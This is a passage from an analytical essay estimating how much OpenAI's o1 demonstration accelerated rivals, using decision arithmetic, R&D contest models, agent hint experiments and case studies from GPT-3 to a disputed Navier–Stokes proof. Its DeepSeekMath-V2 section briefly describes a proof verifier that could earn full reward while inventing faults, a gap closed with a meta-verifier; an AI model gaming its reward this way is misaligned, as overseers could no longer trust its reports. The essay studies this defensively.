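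By February, xAI and Anthropic could also read DeepSeek's report. Copying became much faster once that recipe was public. According to Lambert's *Lecture 5*, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project released the first public data and code for R1-style training of a base model on 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1. It used standard PPO and left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed on 29 April, and Lambert describes the recipe for its larger models as mirroring R1's.

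### Is this a case of multiple discovery?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that discoveries made independently by several people are the normal pattern in science. Calculus and natural selection are famous examples. He thought many discoveries with a single discoverer would have had more if others hadn't stopped work when they heard someone had beaten them. A field reaches a point where the necessary knowledge is available and several people are working on the same problem, so no one person is indispensable.

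The reasoning models fit this pattern fairly well. STaR, GRPO and Tülu 3 came from different institutions and used closely related ideas. VinePPO, which trained models on math problems with a reward for correct answers, appeared in early October 2024, too soon after o1-preview for o1 to have inspired the whole project.

But R1 and Kimi k1.5 can't count as multiples in Merton's sense, because their developers knew about o1. His argument gives reason to think an eventual rediscovery is likely, but little indication of when it would happen. Two people may discover the same thing a month or a decade apart, and cases in which both succeeded can't show how long the slower one would have needed without hearing of the other.

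### How much time did o1's example save?

The example of o1 probably brought the first comparable rival model forward by three to twelve months, most likely about six. This estimate is a judgement based on a handful of cases, so the range is rough.

If o1 saved rivals less than three months, at least one of them must already have been committed to a large training run by September 2024, but no company has published dated records of one. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and it would have had a strong enough base model by December even without o1. But it would still have needed to replace the trained reward model, raise the length limit and keep training for thousands of updates, all without knowing that this would work. Its disappointing early runs on small models would have given it good reason to stop.

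Seeing o1 is unlikely to have saved rivals more than a year, because the experiment was so cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. By early 2025, half a dozen companies had suitable base models and could read Ai2's recipe. For the saving to be longer than a year, all of them would have had to ignore the recipe, or give up on it too early, for that whole time.

OpenAI's description alone, which was what roon complained about, probably saved less time, a few weeks for a team like DeepSeek's and perhaps a few months for a team that would otherwise have bet on tree search. Many researchers bet on tree search even with the description available.

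Dated records could narrow the range considerably. A log showing that DeepSeek ran its Qwen2-Math-7B experiment before 12 September would make a saving of one to three months more likely. The history of Ai2's public code might show when its team first tried verifiable rewards. The most useful evidence would be how much computing power Google and Anthropic used for reinforcement learning in the months before and after o1. A steady increase would suggest that they were already working towards reasoning models, while a sudden jump in late September would suggest that o1 had changed their plans.

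## How much is it worth to know that something can be done?

If o1's example saved its rivals several months, simple arithmetic can show how it might have done so. An existence proof can persuade a company to start a project or continue after early failures, and a direction hint can shorten the list of methods to try.

### Deciding whether to start

Suppose a company is considering a project that would cost $100 million and be worth $500 million if it succeeded. If p is the chance of success, the average profit in millions of dollars is

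500p − 100.

With a 10% chance of success, the company would lose $50 million on average, so it doesn't start the project. With an 80% chance, it would gain $300 million on average, so it starts. It would break even at 20%.

The company's estimate of its chance of success can jump from 10% to 80% without it learning anything technical. Suppose it believes it would have an 80% chance of success if the capability is achievable, but sees only a one-in-eight chance that it is. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A rival's public demonstration shows that the capability is achievable, which leaves only the 20% risk that the company will fail anyway.

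The same news matters much less to a company that was already fairly confident. A company that put its chance of success at 30% would expect to gain $50 million and would start without any demonstration. If DeepSeek had already committed to a large training run by September 2024, for example, o1 could not have affected that decision.

A demonstration shows only that one company can do it with its own staff, chips and data. A university group with a weak base model might raise its estimate of its own chance of success from 2% to 15% and still be right not to start.

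### Narrowing the search

Now suppose the company has started and knows of eight approaches. Exactly one works, all eight look equally likely, and each takes two months to test. If the company tests them one at a time, it needs 4.5 tries on average, or nine months. For n approaches that take t months each, the average is

t · (n + 1) / 2.

A hint that leaves only two approaches reduces the average time to three months. Most of that saving comes from the first, least specific narrowing. Cutting the list from eight approaches to four saves four months, and cutting it from four to two saves two more. Identifying the right approach would save one more month.

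Hints can also be wrong. Some people, for example, wrongly took o1's price as evidence of tree search. If the company tests the two favoured approaches first and both fail, it has spent four months and needs another seven on average to search the other six, for a total of eleven. If q is the chance that the hint is right, the average time is 3q + 11(1 − q) months. This is less than nine months, the average without a hint, whenever q is above 25%, which is the chance that two approaches picked at random would include the right one. So even an unreliable hint helps a little, if the company is willing to go back to the other approaches.

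A rich company could avoid the wait by testing all eight approaches at once. It would finish in two months with or without the hint, but the hint would let it pay for two teams instead of eight.

### Continuing after failure

Failures make a company doubt whether the goal is achievable. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that the capability is achievable. If it is, each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. After n failures, the chance that the capability is achievable has fallen to

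0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1).

If each attempt costs $25 million and success is still worth $500 million, another attempt is worthwhile as long as it has at least a 5% chance of working.

| Failures so far | Chance that it is achievable | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

The company should give up after five failures. But even when the capability is achievable, the first five attempts all fail 33% of the time, so the company would abandon a third of the projects that could have worked. If it knew from a rival that the capability was achievable, it would still estimate a 20% chance of success per attempt however often it had failed, and it would continue.

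Real failures are harder to interpret, because the approach may be flawed or the problem may be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can pay to think up new approaches and must divide a fixed amount of effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one produces a breakthrough sooner if the problem is easy. When the difficulty is known, the best strategy never returns to an abandoned approach, but when it is unknown, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and revisiting old ones. This is because failures of other approaches suggest that the problem is hard, so an earlier approach may have been valid but needed more time.

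Wu's model does not include a rival, but it has implications for how long a company should try each approach after a rival succeeds. If the success suggests that the problem is fairly easy, the company should keep pursuing the goal but drop an unproductive approach sooner, because a valid one would probably have worked by now. If it suggests that the problem is hard but solvable, the company should spend longer on each approach.

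AI models have trouble with this distinction too. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for proving theorems, reports that language models abandon their proof plans too easily. They can't tell a fixable error from a flawed approach, so they switch plans before getting through the hard steps.

### Why a few bits can be worth so much

Information theory measures the information in a message by how unlikely the message was. Learning that something with probability p is true provides log₂(1/p) bits. In the examples above, the company gave the capability a one-in-eight chance of being achievable, so learning that it is achievable provides three bits. Narrowing eight approaches to two provides another two bits. The total of five bits is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter, while a gigabyte of text is eight billion bits.

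But the number of bits doesn't measure what a message is worth to the person who receives it. A message has practical value if it leads someone to make a better decision than they would have made without it. A mathematician who learns that a conjecture is false receives at most a few bits, but can stop looking for a proof and start looking for a counterexample. A gigabyte of chatbot conversations might not change any important decision at a company that has no plans to build a reasoning model.

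Even with the five bits, the company still has to spend the $100 million, and it may need data that a gigabyte of good outputs could supply. A few bits are most valuable when a company has the people, computing power and data to succeed but is doing something else with them.

### Bostrom's hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* draws similar distinctions. It separates data hazards, which come from detailed data, from idea hazards, which come from general ideas. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to a powerful idea or piece of data, even if it is already public. A template hazard comes from giving others an example to imitate, such as a company's processes and organisation.

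Bostrom counts demonstrations as idea hazards. This fits their effect on the decision to start, because people learn something from them that they did not know. But a demonstration can also be an attention hazard. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and that drawing attention to the most powerful ones makes the search much easier. The eight-approaches example illustrates the same effect. In o1's case, OpenAI's announcement showed which of many published ideas deserved a large budget.

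The direction hint was therefore mostly an attention hazard. The eight printed traces were closer to a template, and a full recipe or a large collection of outputs would be a data hazard. "Hazard" is a loaded word here, since a competitor's success need not harm anyone else. Bostrom uses a separate term, "competitiveness hazard", for the narrower risk that information will strengthen a competitor.

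Bostrom also suggests that military secrets might leak faster as a country's technological lead grows. One reason this could be true of demonstrations is that companies learn more when a rival does something they thought unlikely. If they had thought there was a one-in-64 chance that something was achievable, they gain six bits of information from seeing it done, compared with three if they had thought the chance was one in eight.

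### When a rival's success discourages

The calculation so far assumes that success is worth $500 million even if a rival gets there first. In practice, the rival may take most of the customers. If coming second is worth only $120 million, an 80% chance of success brings in $96 million on average, so the $100 million project is no longer worthwhile.

Economists have studied this conflict for decades. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models companies that do not know how hard their research project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a company learns that it is behind, which always hurts its chances of winning, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought. Choi sums up this second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" The model may explain why companies sometimes shelve an innovation instead of using it.

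A lack of success is also informative. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, model companies that are unsure how easily they can innovate. As time passes without success, these companies become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may leave the race. For any given level of optimism, each company tends to spend more when it has more competitors. But the number of competitors also changes how quickly companies become pessimistic, so adding competitors does not necessarily increase research at every point in time.

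*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) analyses both reactions to a rival's progress. The encouragement effect comes from the good news about feasibility, and the competition effect comes from the bad news about falling behind. The contest has two competitors and two stages. The first stage may be impossible, but if a competitor completes it, the second is certain to be possible too. The organiser decides when to announce that somebody has completed the first stage.

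Once the organiser announces a leader, the other competitor knows that the first stage is possible and has to decide whether to continue. It continues if

λ · (μR − c) / (2μ + r) ≥ c.

Here R is the final prize and c is the cost of a month's full effort. The rates at which a competitor completes the first and second stages are λ and μ per month, and r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later money worth less. The fraction is the value of having caught up and racing the leader on equal terms. Multiplying it by λ gives the average benefit of a month's effort. Rearranged, the condition for the follower is

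R ≥ (c/μ) · (1 + (2μ + r)/λ),

while the leader continues if R is at least c/μ.

Suppose a month's effort costs $10 million, the second stage takes ten months on average, and r is 1%. The leader will continue for any prize of $100 million or more. The follower needs at least $184 million if the first stage takes four months on average, and at least $520 million if it takes 20. With a $500 million prize, the follower therefore stays in the race if the first stage averages four months but quits if it averages 20, even though it knows in both cases that the goal is achievable.

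Bimpikis and colleagues explain that the competition effect dominates when everybody is already sure that the goal is attainable, because the others then learn from news of a leader only that they are losing. The encouragement effect can dominate when there is serious doubt that the goal is attainable. Under the follower's condition, encouragement is more likely to lead to action when the prize is large and the first stage is quick to repeat.

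Seeing that rivals have made no progress can also discourage a company. Suppose it is 50% sure that the first stage is possible, and the stage would take four months on average if it is. After six months of its own failures, the company would be about 18% sure. If it could also see that a rival had worked just as hard without success, it would be about 5% sure. Bimpikis and colleagues therefore consider a contest with a silent period, when the organiser announces no partial progress until a set date. They found that a well-chosen silent period gives the organiser a better result than immediate announcements, if expected spending on prizes is the same and the final prize is just large enough to keep the competitor who is behind in the race. Such a silent period also beats announcing nothing until the end if the competitors begin with enough doubt and the second stage is very long.

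Companies that compete in a market have no organiser to make the announcements. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), the company that completes the first stage decides whether to disclose its solution. If it does, it secures the value of that stage, but its rival can then start on the next one. If it stays silent, it can work on the next stage alone, but the rival may soon solve the first stage too and claim a share. A company should quit if it goes long enough without solving the first stage or seeing its rival disclose a solution, because the stage is probably impossible.

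Companies that are behind do not always give up, even in models where the goal is known to be feasible. Many older models assume that a company's past research has no effect on its chance of success today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, instead lets companies build up knowledge over time and finds that, under some conditions, the company that is behind works to catch up.

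These contest models fit o1 only loosely. In Bimpikis and colleagues' contest, the race ends when someone completes the second stage, and the follower gets nothing. Building a reasoning model was more like one stage in a longer race, since a company four months late could still sell its model and use it to build the next one. Rivals also needed months rather than years to catch up. For both reasons, o1 was more likely to encourage rivals than discourage them, which fits the number of companies that soon followed OpenAI.

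### What experiments on hints have found

The best measurements of how much different hints help come from AI agents that try to reproduce known research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors set 21 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to less than three on the same kind of hardware.

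For each of 19 records, Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the code for the previous record and asked it to make the training faster. At level 0 the agent got no hint. A level 1 hint described the next record's changes in pseudocode, an outline of a program in plain steps. Level 2 was a description in ordinary prose, and level 3 was a short research paper. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

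(previous record − agent's time) / (previous record − next record).

For example, if people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, its score would be 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. The table gives the average scores with hints for the best overall search method, which lets the agent debug its code and build on its most successful versions.

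| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Prose description | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

Of the single hints, the one closest to working code helped o3-mini most. The prose description contained much more information than OpenAI revealed about o1's training, but no model given it scored above the 20% ceiling for agents without hints. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it wrote faulty code when it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint, whereas without a hint it often left the program unchanged.

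These agents often had more trouble implementing an improvement than knowing what to implement. In another test, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each record on its own earlier code instead of the human code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the next and none of the one after that. A company that follows a hint through several stages could accumulate errors in the same way, though a skilled team would catch more of them.

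The percentages describe models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Some of the records may also have been in the models' training data. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues compared giving the agent no hint with giving it detailed hints about the method. They never told the agent only that somebody had achieved a certain time, so they did not measure how much it helps to know that an improvement is possible.

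*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for short hints, on problems that a model can solve in one answer. It gave an ordinary language model the beginning of a reasoning trace and measured how much of the trace the model needed to solve each problem. The model solved 36–50% of the problems without help and another 23–33% with a small part of the trace. The most important steps were near the beginning, and for most problems a longer hint did not reliably work better than a shorter one. This fits the idea that a hint helps mainly by setting the direction. But the hints were pieces of reasoning about the problem, which are much more specific than a statement that a solution exists.

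Other evidence from 2026 is about persistence. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering a network with loops. In its prompt, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved, to spend at least eight hours on it before thinking of giving up, and to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

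The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students may spend less time on a problem they expect to be hard. The proof was short and relied mostly on methods people had already tried, which suggests that low expectations, rather than a missing idea, may have held mathematicians back. But this is a single success, and there is no comparison to show what the model would have done without the encouragement.

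In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared one-line prompts with detailed prompts that included an instruction not to give up just because a problem was open. They tested both on six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their program, h1, has a language model write a proof in Lean, submits it to an automatic checker, and makes the model continue if the checker rejects it. Each attempt could cost up to $150. One attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with the short ones.

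That is a large effect, but we can't attribute all of it to the encouragement, because the detailed prompts also described the tools and set rules about disproofs and about leaving the original statement unchanged. An instruction not to give up also differs from evidence that a solution exists, since the model could follow the instruction while still predicting failure.

Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent that can decide for itself when to stop, using the same prompt, proof tools and underlying model. Claude Code solved 73 of 100 advanced algebra problems, and h1 solved 83. The loop in h1 prevents quitting but also summarises what the model has learned from each failed attempt, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that models leave solvable problems unsolved partly because they stop too soon.

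All these experiments assign the agent a task and fund the work, so none can measure the effect on the decision to start, where the arithmetic predicts the largest effect. A better test would give agents or research teams a budget and a choice of projects, some of them impossible. The experimenters would truthfully tell one randomly chosen group that somebody else had completed one of the projects, and tell another group the same thing along with a hint about the method. They could then compare how many participants in each group chose that project, how many failures those participants tolerated before quitting, and how long the successful ones took.

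## Has the same thing happened in other cases?

Past cases are another way to judge how much it helps to know that something can be done. The table orders four of them by how much outsiders knew, from most to least.

| Case | What outsiders knew | Who followed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A full paper | DeepMind, then Meta | 7 months, 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | A talk and an abstract | The Baker laboratory, with lower accuracy | 5½ to 7½ months |
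| Mathematical Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Scores, finished proofs and a few remarks | DeepSeek | About 4 months |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | An inaccurate rumour | OpenAI | 4 days after the rumour |

The followers who knew least were the fastest. Knowing less can't have made them faster, so other differences between the cases must matter more than the amount of published information.

### GPT-3: a full paper

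GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI explained its design and training in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights and training software private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, examines how other organisations caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after the paper.

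DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, a year after training it. Anyone judging by public releases would have thought DeepMind was a year and a half behind OpenAI, when it was really seven months behind. The same problem affects all lags that outsiders calculate from release dates, including those for reasoning models.

Getting enough computing power was the biggest obstacle for followers, and a shortage of experienced engineers came second. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Newer chips account for much of the difference. An organisation that didn't need to be early could save money by waiting two years, so a long lag doesn't always mean the work was difficult.

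Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could make more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3. Using free computing from a cloud company, it trained a model with 20 billion parameters that did not match GPT-3.

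DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. According to the study, they hadn't appreciated how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. DeepMind had started to build larger language models before GPT-3 came out. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" (*Drivers of large language model diffusion*, 2022). Google had paid less attention to size and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

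Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. That matches the estimate for o1 in an earlier section, but both figures are judgements and may agree by chance. Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from that of inside knowledge or the excitement that followed. The excitement grew most when people began posting demonstrations made with OpenAI's API, some time after the paper came out. This fits the view that o1 persuaded rivals partly because they could try it themselves.

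The groups that followed GPT-3 weren't independent in the sense used here, because they had a written description of the method. Meta also used Megatron-LM, open software from Nvidia that replaced some of the training tools OpenAI had kept private. Even with this help, they still needed several million dollars' worth of computing.

### AlphaFold 2: a talk and an abstract

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, so researchers try to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Every two years they test their methods in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet made public. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat every other entry by a wide margin at CASP14 in late 2020.

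DeepMind described the system in an abstract and a 30-minute talk. It released no code and did not say when scientists would be able to use the program. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, listed five advances that DeepMind had disclosed:

1. AlphaFold 2 starts from a raw alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins, instead of from statistics calculated from the alignment.
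2. It uses attention, which can directly relate amino acids that are far apart in the chain, where earlier systems used convolution, which works mainly on neighbours.
3. It processes the sequences and a map of distances between amino acids on two parallel tracks, and repeatedly passes information between them.
4. It then refines the positions of the atoms directly, using a network that treats a rotated protein as the same protein.
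5. DeepMind trained all the parts together, using the error in the final structure to adjust every one of them.

This hint about which direction to take was far more detailed than the one OpenAI gave for o1. A competitor still had to work out how to connect the parts, how large to make them and how to train them.

Minkyung Baek and her colleagues in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Their first success was a two-track network that did considerably better than the laboratory's own CASP14 system. They then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, so that the network could update its representations of sequence, distance and shape together. AlphaFold 2 processed three-dimensional positions after the other two tracks had finished. With the same training data, the three-track network did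 better than the two-track one.

The team called its system RoseTTAFold. By 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after DeepMind's result, it was running in CAMEO, a continuous public test of prediction programs. It beat all the other programs evaluated there on 69 medium and hard targets, but AlphaFold 2 was not one of those programs. The team posted a preprint in June and published in *Science* on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper came out in *Nature*.

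UW Medicine's announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, said the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. In the scientific paper, Baek and colleagues wrote that RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the CASP14 proteins but was still not as good. They suggested that the gap might exist because their graphics cards were too small for larger models, because DeepMind had a better design or training objective, or because DeepMind used its network more intensively. DeepMind had reported running several chips for days on a single prediction. One version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, after an hour and a half of database searches.

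RoseTTAFold was useful even though it did not match AlphaFold 2. Researchers had failed to work out protein structures from four sets of X-ray measurements when they used previously known structures as a starting point. The team solved all four using RoseTTAFold's predictions, while predictions from the laboratory's older program did not work.

Baker credited DeepMind, telling *Science* that "our work is really based on their advances," as GeekWire reported. The result still counts as an independent replication, and it is a clearer example than R1, because the Baker laboratory trained on a public database of measured structures and did not need AlphaFold 2's outputs. The laboratory already had years of experience with the problem, and one of its entries had come second to DeepMind at CASP14.

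### The 2025 Olympiad: a few remarks

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. In the announcement, quoted by Willison, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling".

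Noam Brown said OpenAI's model could think for hours and used new experimental techniques, but he gave no technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. OpenAI published the finished proofs. Critics complained that it had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training data or costs, according to another Decoder article.

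Rivals already knew about reinforcement learning and test-time compute from o1, so these remarks gave them little direction. But they could learn that the approach could be extended to proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. OpenAI had evidently found a way to grade proofs reliably, or to do without grading them, but did not say how.

DeepSeek published its own solution about four months later, roughly the same lag as between o1 and R1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to mark proofs and then used its marks as rewards. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team then trained the marking model, called the verifier,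 with the reward

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. The verifier also had to list the faults it had found.

The team noticed that a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults, and still receive the full reward. So they trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

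Finally, the team trained a model to write proofs and assess them itself. If the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and m is the rating of the writer's self-assessment, from 0 to 1. If the proof is worthless (s = 0), a writer that claims it is perfect gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it well gets 0.24. For a proof with small gaps, an honest and accurate assessment earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, while a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. Only a correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns the full 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

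As the writer's proofs improved, the verifier had to improve too. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used meta-verification to confirm the reported faults, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely. The resources needed for such retraining were one reason DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1, but for proofs it had no simple check to use instead.

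For the hardest problems, DeepSeek also used a lot of test-time compute. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and had the model check each one 64 times. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports from its checks, and had the model write 512 revised versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

DeepSeek's final model solved five of the six Olympiad problems and earned 83.3% of the points, the same percentage as OpenAI's model, which had scored 35 out of 42. OpenAI's result is more impressive because its model took the test under contest conditions, while DeepSeek's used a large search after the problems had been public for months. DeepSeek's model also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90.

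Copying is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's result. OpenAI had not released its model, so there was almost nothing to distil beyond a handful of published proofs. Whether the announcement made much difference is harder to judge. DeepSeek had a good reason of its own to work on proofs, since R1's training did not cover them. Google DeepMind had won gold at the same Olympiad with a version of its Deep Think system, so several companies were close. OpenAI's project was also young. It was the work of three people who had started only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

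### Navier–Stokes: an inaccurate rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting the viscosity to zero gives the Euler equations. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes version one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

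The institute accepts a solution to any of four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Versions C and D require an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force. In C and D, a mathematician can therefore choose the motion first and then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but it is hard to find a motion that blows up while the calculated force stays smooth. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls this route to the prize a controversial loophole.

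On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of versions C and D, checked in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the work began after the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August and was impressed by its results, so it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumour was about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

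Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the larger problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. The company used its programming tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. Converting it into Lean took another 17 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion tokens, and Axios reported a cost in the "millions of dollars".

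The rumour was wrong. The mathematicians behind it, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a version of the Euler problem with a smooth outside force, which is an important result but not a Millennium problem. They had worked together privately, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even a false existence proof can affect a company's decision, because the company acts on what it believes about its chances. If Navier–Stokes had been out of reach, OpenAI would have wasted several million dollars because of a false report. But the rumour had some basis, since people using similar models had made unexpected progress on a related problem.

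The rumour may not have saved OpenAI much time. A company with a far better model would probably have tried it on famous open problems within weeks anyway. Blowup was also an obvious target by then. In June, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* had described attempts on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, some with AI. OpenAI's own Euler solution was probably a better reason than the rumour to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, because it showed what this model could do.

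### Did the mathematicians' approach reach OpenAI?

OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted it to start. The dispute is about whether OpenAI also received information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's method or used their private work as training data.

Buckmaster has argued that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then took the same approach, which uses an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and Buckmaster said that almost nobody else he knew of was applying it to the Millennium problem. He did not believe that a model would choose it within a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. In a statement reported by Wright (2026) in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, he wrote that he got no answer when he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those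 sessions.

Buckmaster originally said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data. By October, the two mathematicians were accusing the company of ripping off their unpublished work, according to The Week's *Proof* (2026).

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before the pair released it, and said nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it considered this unlikely. Axios noted that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out.

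The mathematics supports OpenAI in part. Its agents solved the Euler problem with no outside force, which is in one respect a stronger result than the pair's, since zero force is also a smooth force. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said the agents had done this by totally different means. But the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, though Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

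Similarity alone isn't strong evidence of a leak. The prize rules allow an outside force, and OpenAI said it had given each of the four versions to some of its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Buckmaster's suspicion is also reasonable, given the timing and the drafts in Codex. OpenAI's complete prompts, the agents' early messages and its training records could settle most of the question. For instance, if the agents had started on outside forces before anyone suggested it, a leak through the prompts would be much less likely, though training could still have influenced them.

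The undisputed part is already worrying for anyone trying to keep research private. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its potential. He also worried that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas and that good open problems would become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026).

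### Capabilities that rivals were slow to match

These four cases are a biased sample, because teams that fail to reproduce a method rarely publish the failure. Rivals took much longer to match some other announced capabilities.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with high test scores, but withheld the model's size, training data and method. Google announced a model with comparable scores, Gemini Ultra, almost nine months later. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, nearly a year after GPT-4. These lags were two to three times as long as the one between o1 and R1, although both companies had excellent researchers and anyone could use GPT-4. Rivals had already learned from GPT-3 that larger models worked better, so GPT-4 probably did little to change their plans. They still had to obtain the chips and data and train the models.

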